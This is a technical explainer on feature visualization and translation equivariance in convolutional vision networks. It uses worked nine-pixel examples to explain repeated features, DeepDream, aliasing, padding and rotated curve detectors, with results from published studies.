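A small network shows how the channel objective affects these identical detectors. The input is a row of nine pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The filter, with weights (−1, 2, −1) and a ReLU after it, responds to a bright pixel with dark pixels on both sides. Without padding, the filter can be centered on pixels 2 to 8, so the channel has seven neurons.

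| White pixels | Activations at positions 2 to 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 8 |
| All nine | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show equivariance, since moving the spot three pixels moves the activation of 2 three positions. The last column is the channel objective, computed here as a sum. Researchers usually take the mean, which is this sum divided by seven and is maximized by the same image. One spot gives an objective of 2, and the program can raise it by adding more spots, up to four.

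The total activation cannot exceed 8 for any image. A single activation is at most 2. Two neighbouring activations also add up to at most 2, because if both neurons are active, their sum is x[i] + x[i+1] − x[i−1] − x[i+2], and the first two terms are at most 1 each. The seven neurons form three neighbouring pairs with one left over, so the total is at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8.

The negative weights set the spacing. Two adjacent spots produce no more total response than one, since each lies in the other's dark surround. With one dark pixel between them they no longer interfere, and that pixel serves as the surround of both. So although there are seven neurons, only four spots fit. Real detectors are much more complicated, but the same trade-off should apply, with copies packing together until one starts to weaken the response to the next. The gaps between the eyes in a channel picture therefore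 give some indication of how much room the detector needs around an eye, but little of how far apart a dog's eyes are.

Gradient ascent gets stuck at the row with three spots. Every white pixel is already at its limit, and brightening any of the dark pixels between them would lower the sum, so the program stops at 6. The starting noise determines which arrangement it reaches. The same thing happens on a larger scale in InceptionV1. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) points out that two runs with the same objective put the eyes in different places.

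### Pictures of a single neuron

The objective for the single neuron at position 5 is 2x₅ − x₄ − x₆, as long as that number is above zero. It reaches its maximum of 2 when pixel 5 is white and pixels 4 and 6 are black. The gradient is 2 for pixel 5 and −1 for each of its neighbours. It is 0 for the other six pixels, which lie outside the receptive field, so they keep their starting values. A second spot at pixel 8 would not lower the objective, but the gradient would not produce one.

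A picture of one neuron should therefore contain one patch of pattern with nothing around it, even deep in a classifier, because only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has a real effect. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured that fraction in two AlexNet-style networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. They took the images that activated a channel most, covered about 5,000 small patches of each image one at a time, and recorded how much the activation changed. In both networks, the theoretical field in the last pooling layer is 195 pixels wide. The measured fields averaged about 70 pixels in the ImageNet network and 72 in the other, so roughly an eighth of the theoretical area had a noticeable effect.

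The area outside the neuron's receptive field is rarely completely empty, because the methods for suppressing noise also spread the gradient. Random jitter moves the image under the neuron, so pixels just outside the field sometimes fall inside it. In the Fourier basis, the program changes waves that span the whole image instead of individual pixels, so a wave that raises the neuron's activation in the middle also leaves a trace at the edges. The viewer then sees a fainter pattern around the feature and can't easily tell whether it affects the neuron.

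### Eyes without faces

Both kinds of picture tend to show parts of objects. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) complain of ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces, which are recognizable but do not fit together into a whole.

For a channel in the middle of a network, the objective is enough to explain the repetition. It is a sum of terms, one for each position, and each term depends mainly on a small patch of the image. An eye raises the term for its own patch. A muzzle in the correct place below the eye might raise that term a little more if the detector uses that cue, but no term increases because two eyes belong to the same dog. If a face takes up the space of four eyes and the detector responds only to eyes, four separate eyes score higher than a face with two.

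Repetition also appears in pictures of classes, where the program maximizes a single output and there is no channel to average over. In InceptionV1 the reason is easy to find. The network itself averages each channel of mixed5b over all positions, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant:

s[k] = bₖ + Σ_z W[k, z] · mean of a[x, y, z] over all x and y

Maximizing the score for "ostrich" is therefore the same as maximizing a weighted mixture of channel objectives. An ostrich head adds to the score wherever it appears, and a second head adds to it further.

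That can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues worked with a version of AlexNet, which has no such averaging step. Its last layers have separate weights for each position, and the fragments repeat anyway. They attribute the repetition to the gradient. Each step towards "ostrich" strengthens the ostriches already in the image and also starts new ones, and the program can't separate the two effects because the gradient combines them in one list of numbers. The nine-pixel example shows the same effect. If pixel 3 has a value of 0.6, pixel 6 has 0.1 and the rest are black, the gradient of the channel objective is 2 at both spots, so the faint spot grows as fast as the strong one.

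Center-biased regularization reduces the repetition of features such as eyes across the image. It first optimizes the image with heavy smoothing, which leaves room for only one large, blurry object, usually in the middle. It then sharpens the image, with more steps for pixels near the centre than for those near the edge. The resulting images have far fewer duplicates, though the method does not guarantee a single object. At least some of the repetition therefore came from the optimizer rather than from what the network had learned.

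Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that different areas of the image come to show different versions of a class, such as red peppers in one corner and green ones in another. To counter this, they started each run from an average of similar photographs.

### DeepDream

The most famous pictures with too many eyes come from DeepDream, which Google engineers made public in June 2015. The method, described in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), starts from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens whatever a whole layer, instead of one channel, already responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like a bird, the bird detectors respond more strongly, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

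The squares in the layer objective produce this feedback. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each neuron influences the image in proportion to its current activation. A neuron with an activation of 6 has twelve times the influence of one with an activation of 0.5, and a neuron with an activation of zero has no influence. A plain sum would give all active neurons equal weight. TensorFlow's tutorial version uses a plain sum over the chosen layers and still produces dreamlike pictures, so the squares are not essential to that effect.

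Every position has all the detectors, so an eye can start to form wherever the texture is faintly eye-like. Which features appear depends on the photograph. In the 2015 examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. In *DeepDream*, Miller describes Mordvintsev's first picture, made from a photograph of a cat. The cat has two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches, and a couple of spiders have emerged from the background.

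DeepDream also repeats features at different sizes, which weight sharing alone does not explain. A convolutional detector has a fixed size in pixels, so the program works on the image at several scales in turn. An eye drawn on a shrunken copy grows when the program enlarges the image, and the next round adds small eyes to the enlarged image.

### Are the dogs there because of ImageNet?

DeepDream pictures are full of eyes and dogs, and the usual explanation is that ImageNet is full of animals. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 animal classes among the 1,000 in the ImageNet competition, including 127 domestic breeds. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that their network had trained mostly on images of animals, but "mostly" is too strong for these 1,000 classes.

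Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organizers replaced 90 other classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) reports that dogs make up 12 percent of the data and attributes the dogs in the pictures to the organizers' choice.

There is good evidence that the training data determine what appears. *Inceptionism* shows dreams made from pure noise by a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places, and they look like fantastic architecture. The network design and the method are the same, and because the dreams start from noise, no input photograph could have influenced them. However, these are a few selected pictures, and nobody counted what was in them.

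Counts of detectors also suggest that a network's features depend on its training data. In the ImageNet network that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2014, people identified 15 of the 256 channels in the last pooling layer as dog detectors, and several more as detectors of dogs' legs or bodies. The network trained on places had 15 channels for buildings instead. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) then changed the training data of a single network. When they took a network trained on places and continued its training on ImageNet, several channels turned into dog detectors. When they switched from ImageNet to places, two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows, and one that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. This is the strongest evidence of the three because the researchers compared the same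 channels before and after the change.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that dogs appear simply because the network saw so many of them. Fifteen channels out of 256 is 6 percent, half the dogs' share of the data, although counting the detectors of dog parts would narrow the gap. *Places* (2016) reports that the ImageNet network also has more detectors for people's heads than the places network does, yet only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people. Household objects make up many of the classes but rarely appear in DeepDream pictures.

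A better explanation may be that networks learn detectors for whatever helps to tell many classes apart. The 2014 study tested this on the places network. The number of detectors for a type of object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it was the most informative clue. By the same logic, a detector for dogs' eyes or snouts is useful for over a hundred breeds, and some kind of eye detector is useful for most animal classes. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* similarly suggests that one detector can serve all birds, which have eyes and beaks, but not household objects such as a saxophone and an umbrella, which have little in common.

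This explanation fits what people see, but the correlations come from scenes, not dogs. In ImageNet, more dog classes also means more dog photographs, so the two explanations make nearly the same prediction. A cleaner test would be to merge the breeds into one class, keep all the photographs, train the same network again, and compare the dreams. The comparisons above replace the entire dataset.

Some of the dogs appear because of choices people made. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that released the code, explains that the user picks the layer and that lower layers give only strokes and textures. Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's notebook, runs its first example on the layer known elsewhere as mixed4c, which is between mixed4a, where dog eyes appear, and mixed4d, where dog snouts appear. People also chose which pictures to share, and dogs in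 the sky are more striking than brushstrokes.

The common account is right that the animals come from the training data. Its explanation of why dogs stand out is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't explain the repetition. A network trained without dog labels will cover the picture with towers for the same reasons that InceptionV1 covers it with eyes.

### Semi-transparent pictures

Almost everything in a channel picture matters to the channel's activation, because every pixel is close to the centre of some neuron's receptive field. A single-neuron picture is harder to read, because the areas that drive the neuron look no different from those that barely affect it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by letting the picture be partly transparent.

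Each pixel gets a fourth number, its opacity α, between 0 and 1. The network accepts only ordinary colour images, so before every step the program lays the picture over a background:

O = I · α + B · (1 − α)

Here I is the colour in the picture, B is the colour of the background and O is the colour that the network receives. The program draws a new random background at every step. If the background were always black, a transparent area would look the same to the network as a black one. Because the background keeps changing, an area can stay transparent only if the neuron responds well whatever shows through. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that photographs and several kinds of noise all worked as backgrounds, provided they were random enough, and ultimately uses smooth noise.

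Left to itself, the program would make everything opaque, because full control over the image never hurts. So the objective changes to

new objective = old objective × (1 − mean of α)

If the picture is nearly opaque, the second factor is close to zero, and clearing pixels increases the product most. If the picture is nearly transparent, raising the activation increases the product more. Making one pixel more opaque in an image of N pixels increases the product only if (1 − mean of α) times the resulting rise in the old objective is greater than the old objective divided by N.

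For the spot detector at position 5, suppose the background pixels vary independently between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. If only pixel 5 is opaque, and white, its neighbours come from the background and the activation averages 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Eight ninths of the picture is transparent, so the new objective is 1 × 8/9, or about 0.89. If pixels 4 and 6 are opaque too, and black, the activation is always 2 and the objective rises to 2 × 6/9, or about 1.33. If the other six pixels were also opaque, the activation would still be 2 but the objective would fall to 0. The best picture is therefore a white pixel between two black ones, with the rest transparent, and the three opaque pixels are the neuron's receptive field. With a fixed black background, the program would have left the two black pixels transparent, and we would not have learned that they have to be dark.

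Transparent areas may still have some influence, but too little to outweigh the penalty on opacity. The method also finds what matters only in a picture optimized to activate the neuron. To find what matters in a photograph, researchers still have to cover parts of it and measure the change in the neuron's activation, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did.

### Does a neuron need many eyes?

A picture covered in eyes does not imply that the neuron counts eyes or responds only when there are several, as the nine-pixel example shows. In the best image for the channel, four neurons have an activation of 2 and the other three have 0. The researcher's program adds these to get 8, but no single neuron has that activation. The neuron at position 5, whose own best image is one white spot, has an activation of 0 here because its centre pixel is dark and both neighbours are bright.

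The picture alone doesn't show whether a filter detects a single spot or a pair. Take a second filter with weights (−1, 2, −1, 2, −1), which responds most to two spots with a dark pixel between them. It fits at positions 3 to 7, and its channel objective has a maximum of 12, with an activation of 4 at each of positions 3, 5 and 7. The image that reaches this maximum has white pixels at 2, 4, 6 and 8. This is the same picture as for the first filter, which detects a single spot.

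In the single-neuron pictures for position 5, the first filter gives one spot and the second gives two. For a real channel, a researcher can make the same comparison, or cover one eye in a photograph of a dog and see whether the activation at the other eye falls. Neurons in later layers may well add up eyes from different places, as InceptionV1's final averaging does for the channels of mixed5b, but a picture of a mixed4a channel isn't evidence for or against this.

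## How exactly does a network treat a shifted image the same way?

The derivation of equivariance assumed a network with no stride, no pooling and no image borders, and InceptionV1 has all three. Its mixed4 layers have one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction. Even far from the borders, the design guarantees that activations shift without changing only when the image moves by a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one whole-pixel shift in 256. For all other shifts, the activations match approximately, and how closely they match depends on the trained weights.

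### Stride and aliasing

When the spot detector runs on nine pixels, a white spot on pixel 4 gives an activation of 2 at position 4 and 0 everywhere else. A stride of 2 keeps only the activations at even positions, so it keeps the 2. If the spot moves one pixel to the right, the 2 moves to position 5 and the stride discards it. The next layer receives only zeros, even though the detector responded just as strongly.

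Blurring the activations before discarding half of them prevents this. With weights of (1, 2, 1)/4, each activation becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

| White pixel | Activations at positions 2 to 8 | Kept at 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Kept if blurred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

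With blurring, the kept values add up to 1 in both cases, so their average over positions no longer depends on where the spot is. The individual values still differ, but two values of 1/2 reasonably describe a spot that lies between two cells.

The lost spot is a case of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid turns into a coarser one. White spots on pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the activations 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. A stride of 2 keeps 2, 2, 2, 2, the same values it would keep from a constant response of 2. If the spots move by one pixel, it keeps 0, 0, 0, 0. The alternating pattern becomes a constant whose level depends on how the spots line up with the grid. The same error happens over time in films, where wheels can seem to turn backwards if the frame rate is too low.

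According to the sampling theorem, a grid can represent a wave only if it has more than two samples per cycle. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so a stride of 2 samples each cycle only once. Blurring turns the stripes into a constant 1 everywhere except at the ends, so no stripes remain to alias.

### Anti-aliased pooling

Max pooling with a stride has the same problem. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) repaired it by splitting the operation into two steps and putting a blur between them. The network first takes the maximum at every position, which is equivariant. After the blur, it keeps only every second result, which is where the aliasing occurs in ordinary max pooling.

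His example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling over pairs, with a stride of 2, gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one place it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the total from 2 to 4. With the (1, 2, 1)/4 blur, the output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, and the total is 3 both times. For a convolution with a stride, the equivalent fix is to compute the convolution and ReLU at every position, blur the result, and then discard the positions that the stride skips.

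Zhang measured the loss of equivariance inside VGG, an older convolutional network, trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. He let both the images and the convolutions wrap around at the edges so that borders could not affect the result. The network was exactly equivariant up to the first pooling step. After that, it was exactly equivariant only for shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and this number doubled with each further pooling layer. The blurred version stayed much closer to equivariance throughout.

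On ImageNet, Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two shifted versions of a photograph. His strongest filter raised the consistency of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, by 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers instead raised it by only 0.6. The filters also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes information.

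### One-pixel shifts that change the label

Much of the interest in this problem came from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*. They tested six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and changed each photograph in four ways:

- They cut out a random square, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
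- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colours that continued the photograph.
- They kept the small photograph in place on black and made it one pixel larger.

People cannot see the difference between the two versions in any of these tests. Yet the label changed almost 30 percent of the time for the hardest combinations of network and test. Three of the networks changed their label for 6 to 7 percent of the cropped photographs, but for 18 to 20 percent of the small photographs on a black background. Unlike in work on adversarial examples, nobody searched for shifts that would change the label.

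Azulay and Weiss argue that the difference arises because small photographs on black backgrounds are unlike the training images. A one-pixel shift almost never caused a failure on cropped photographs that closely resembled training images, but it did close to 30 percent of the time on unusual ones. They also trained classifiers on the activations of earlier layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 percent of the time for the earliest layers and more often for later ones. Pictures of edges and simple textures therefore come from the part of the network where equivariance is most reliable.

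Azulay and Weiss also explain why blurring is only a partial remedy. In the spot example, blurring gives a single sample of 1 in one case and two samples of 0.5 in the other. If the next layer subtracts 0.6 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first case gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, so the spot disappears again. When they tested Zhang's anti-aliased networks on small photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time.

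A network with no stride doesn't have this problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary version. Large photographs, though, would require too much computation.

### How pooling makes one neuron tolerant

In an equivariant channel that detects eyes, the neuron at a given position should respond less when the eye moves away from it. With pooling, that neuron can still respond if the eye moves only slightly.

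Suppose a neuron takes the largest of the spot detector's activations at positions 4, 5 and 6. It outputs 2 if the white spot is on pixel 4, 5 or 6, and 0 if the spot is on pixel 3 or 7, so it tolerates a movement of one pixel either way from pixel 5. An optimized picture of this neuron could easily contain a single spot on pixel 5, and would then look just like a picture of the spot detector at position 5, which tolerates no movement.

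*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty with cells in the visual cortex. Simple cells respond to stripes of a certain width and angle in a certain place. Complex cells respond to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall. The position of the bands is called the phase, so complex cells are phase-invariant. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by supposing that each complex cell pools several simple cells. In the paper's model of a complex cell, every phase gave more than 80 percent of the maximum response, but one gave a slightly stronger response than the rest. Four of six optimization runs from random noise ended at the image with that phase.

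To find the other images, the researchers optimized several at once. They maximized the sum of three terms: the neuron's activation for every image, the likelihood of the images under a learned model of natural images, and λ times the distance between the two most similar images. They measured this distance using the activations in the preceding layer, and chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum.

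They applied this to single neurons in the early and middle layers of the 19-layer VGG-19. In one of these layers, the minimum distance between images could at least double for every channel, and grow a hundredfold for some, without losing more than a tenth of the activation. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position and rotation. Another responded to a circular shape in several sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

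To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues optimized an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the neuron. The crops activated some texture neurons about as strongly as those neurons' own best images did, which is close to perfect phase invariance. They activated shape neurons much less strongly than those neurons' best images did.

Pooling alone cannot produce all this tolerance, because a network with the same layers but random weights had much less of it. ResNet-50 had far fewer phase-invariant neurons than VGG-19, although both were trained on ImageNet, so the result may not hold for InceptionV1.

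The study also identifies a weakness of channel pictures. Because they are optimized to activate a channel at every position, they cannot show whether a single neuron's response depends on where a pattern falls within its receptive field. One VGG-19 neuron responded to a circular pattern in the top right corner of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. The image optimized for all crops, which is much like a channel picture, looked like a field of slanted edges with no circle.

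### Zero padding and absolute position

Padding makes the borders of an image different from the interior, so a network can detect absolute position even though its weights are shared. If all nine pixels are white, the spot detector gives 0 at every interior position. With a zero added at each end of the row, the detector also fits on pixels 1 and 9, where it computes 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. The activations are then 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the detector responds at the ends of the row even though the row contains no spots.

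Later layers can carry this signal inwards. A second filter with weights (1, 0, 0) copies the activation from the left-hand neighbour, so when applied to the row above, it is active only at position 2. Applying it again gives a response only at position 3, and so on. Although each filter uses the same weights everywhere, the resulting neurons respond because of their position. Kayhan and van Gemert argue in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that convolutional layers can exploit absolute location. In InceptionV1, the receptive fields in mixed4d are wide enough that padding can, in principle, affect even the neurons in the middle.

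There is evidence that the final output of trained networks still depends partly on an object's position. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) cut 200 objects out of photographs and placed each one at every possible position on a white background, in two sizes, producing 6.5 million images. They then compared the networks' last-layer outputs for different positions of the same object.

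When an object moved by a few pixels, the similarity of the outputs rose and fell in a regular grid pattern, as expected from aliasing. Zhang's anti-aliased networks had much less of this pattern, or none, but they were hardly better than ordinary networks when the object moved across the whole image. Lee and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two outputs have the same proportions. For the larger objects, the average similarity between the output for an object in the top left corner and the outputs for other positions was 0.945 for ResNet-50 and 0.948 for its anti-aliased version.

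Next they trained a simple linear classifier for each object to predict from the network's output which half of the image the object was in. With ResNet-50's class scores, the classifiers were right 99.2 percent of the time for left and right, and 88.9 percent for top and bottom, where guessing would give 50. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before it computes these scores, so if the network were exactly equivariant, the scores would contain no information about the object's position. Anti-aliasing barely changed these results either, which makes padding a plausible cause. But the comparison does not separate padding from other causes, and a classifier trained on one object does not show that the network has a general signal for "left".

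### Measuring equivariance with the Lie derivative

Tests that shift an image by whole pixels miss errors that can appear when an object moves by half a pixel. In a layer without stride, ReLU is exactly equivariant to a one-pixel shift. But ReLU also sets the negative half of a smooth wave to zero, leaving sharp corners that contain higher frequencies than the original wave. If these frequencies are too high for the grid to represent, they alias, and a half-pixel shift of the input no longer produces a half-pixel shift of the output.

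Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of extremely small shifts. Write Sₜ for a shift of t pixels. The procedure shifts the image by t, runs the network f, and shifts the output back by t. If f is equivariant, this gives f(x) for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes as t moves away from 0:

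Lf(x) = d/dt [S₋ₜ f(Sₜ x)] at t = 0

Class scores have no position, so there is nothing to shift back, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the scores change as the image moves. To get the error, the researchers square each score's rate of change, then average over the scores and over many images. If a network had two scores, changing by 0.3 and −0.4 per pixel of movement, the error for that image would be (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125. A perfectly invariant network would have an error of 0.

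The chain rule also splits the error into contributions from each layer. A layer's contribution is its own Lie derivative multiplied by how much later layers enlarge or reduce it. In convolutional networks, most of the error came from strides, pooling and nonlinear steps such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest part came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches and is equivalent to a convolution with a very large stride.

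Gruver and colleagues compared the equivariance errors of 410 trained classifiers. More accurate networks had lower errors, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks and vision transformers did not differ significantly. Many transformers had lower errors than many convolutional networks, although nothing in a transformer's design enforces equivariance. Zhang's blurring reduced the error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more.

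This comparison is convincing evidence about how class scores respond to small shifts, and the trends were similar for shifts of up to 10 pixels. It is much weaker evidence about the inner channels that feature visualization depicts, because two networks can have equally stable scores even if one has eye detectors that work everywhere and the other has separate detectors for different parts of the image.

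### Newer networks

By 2024, the labels that networks gave images had become fairly stable under one-pixel shifts, but the activations behind those labels had not. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, so that one row or column of pixels left each image and a new one entered, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They checked each photograph's label and which of 1,300 other images from the same class had the most similar activations.

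| Network | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same nearest image, random shift | Same nearest image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC, a convolutional network designed against aliasing | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

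The nearest-image test is strict because all the candidates belong to one class, so a tiny change in the activations may swap two that are almost equally close. AFC still did much better on it than the others, so much of the instability is avoidable.

Transformers can benefit from the same approach. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt XCiT, a vision transformer that also contains convolutions, with anti-aliasing filters in every layer that needed them. The ordinary small version predicted the same label after 91.4 percent of random whole-pixel shifts and 89.8 percent of half-pixel shifts. The alias-free version did so for 99.5 and 99.4 percent, and its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. These shifts wrapped the image around at the edges, which suits the design, but under realistic shifts the alias-free version was also the most robust network tested. Training it took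 487 hours instead of 69, which may explain why few people build networks this way.

Position information also persists in vision transformers, which are usually given it deliberately through an encoding of where each patch lies. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of activations predicts a patch's coordinates well in all the DINO models tested, including DINOv3, whose encoding uses only relative positions. The same test found much less position information in several other transformers, including CLIP. *INSID3* (2026) reports that DINOv3 has a stronger position bias than DINOv2, and that suppressing this bias made matching parts of objects between photographs substantially more accurate.

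The bias is easiest to see in images where position should not matter, such as those of material textures. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating an electron microscope, averages DINOv3's activations over 45 such images. Patches near the edge had activations similar to those of other edge patches, and the effect was stronger in later layers. A DINOv3 feature may therefore respond partly to a place in the image, which would not show in a picture of the feature's content, such as the ones Zhou and colleagues made with EnergyDPS.

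### Borders and grids in feature visualizations

Padding can change a channel picture near its edges. Without padding, the best picture for the spot detector has white spots on pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a zero at each end, the channel has nine neurons, and the best picture has spots on pixels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for a total activation of 10. The spots on pixels 1 and 9 have only one dark neighbour inside the picture, because the padding supplies the other. In a real channel picture, a feature at the border may similarly look incomplete because the zeros outside the frame supply part of the pattern. Copies near the middle are therefore better evidence of what the detector responds to than, for example, half an eye at the border.

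Stride affects where the copies appear. If the spot detector's channel keeps only even positions, spots on pixels 3, 5 and 7 add nothing to the objective, and plain optimization will put every spot on an even pixel. The stride causes this placement, so it isn't evidence of what the detector responds to. Random jitter largely removes the effect, because each spot then counts about half of the time wherever it is. The padding and jitter in the 2017 recipe also vary where the picture's edge meets the network's border, but the network still adds zeros inside its own layers.

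To test whether position matters, a researcher can optimize an image for each of two neurons in the same channel, one in the centre of the grid and one near a corner. If the channel were exactly equivariant, the best patterns would match. Separate runs can produce different images even then, so it helps to place the pattern from one run at the other neuron's position and measure the activation there. The same check works with photographs. If an activation halves when the photograph moves by three pixels, it is a poor basis for deciding what the neuron detects. Averaging over several small shifts gives a steadier number.

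## Which copies of a feature does a network learn for itself?

Convolution gives a network copies of each detector at different positions, but no other kind of copy. The network has to learn a separate channel to detect the same curve in another orientation, size or colour.

A fully connected network, in which every neuron has its own weight for every pixel, has to learn even the copies at different positions for itself. When it trains on images, its first layer learns small striped edge filters again and again, at many positions, angles and sizes. A convolutional network doesn't have to relearn a filter at each position, and Olah and colleagues say this greatly increases how much it can learn from the same data. But its first layer still contains many filters that differ only in rotation, size or hue.

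Later layers of InceptionV1 contain learned copies too, each one a separate channel.

| Transformation | Features with transformed copies | Where the copies are |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, edges | Mostly early layers |
| Size | Circles | Usually in different layers, small ones first |
| Hue | A spot of one colour surrounded by the opposite colour | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
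| Mirroring | Dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |

The symmetry of a feature limits how many distinct copies it can have. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors only need to cover 180 degrees, while curve detectors need the full 360. In some families, the detectors differ in ways that don't correspond to a simple operation on the image, as with detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs.

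### Ten rotated curve detectors

The best-studied family is a set of ten channels in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Their optimized pictures look like rotated versions of one another, but this is only weak evidence that the channels behave the same way.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) took images that strongly activated one channel, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole family of curve detectors. As the images turned, the original channel's activation fell and the activation of the channel for the next angle rose. They also drew artificial curves with different angles and radii. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above a channel's average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. But the detectors are fragile, because barely visible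 changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten channels, without seeing the activations. When the channel responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. Weak responses were far more common, though, and with each image weighted by its activation, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55 percent of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires, and found subtle curves in many images Cammarata had marked as having none. The evidence that these channels are rotated copies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they detect only curves.

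In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, using what they knew about how InceptionV1 detects curves. The small network's curve detectors responded much like the ones InceptionV1 had learned, across a range of angles and radii.

### Symmetry in the weights

Rotated copies in two successive layers should have matching weights between them. Let a be a channel in one layer and b a channel in the next, and let T(a) be the channel that detects a's feature after some transformation, such as a quarter turn. The symmetry is

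W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two features depends only on how they relate to each other. Weight sharing is the same rule for shifts, which the network's design enforces exactly, while training produces the rule only approximately for other transformations.

Suppose two layers each have four curve detectors, rotated a quarter turn apart. The weight between a detector in the first layer and one in the second is 3 if they are at the same angle, −2 if they are at opposite angles, and 0 otherwise. Each second-layer detector applies a ReLU to its weighted sum.

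| | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, original image | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later layer, original image | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Early layer, image turned by 90° | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Later layer, image turned by 90° | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The later "up" detector, for example, computes 3 × 4 − 2 × 0 = 12 for the original image. When the image turns, the activations in both layers shift by one detector. The later layer is equivariant because the earlier layer is equivariant and the weights between them are symmetric.

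InceptionV1 has a similar pattern between the curve detectors of mixed3a and mixed3b. Each mixed3a detector excites the mixed3b detector at the same angle and inhibits the one at the opposite angle. Each connection is also a small patch of weights rather than a single number, and the patch has to rotate along with the detectors. Between detectors at matching angles, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Olah and colleagues chose four detectors with especially clean weights for this example.

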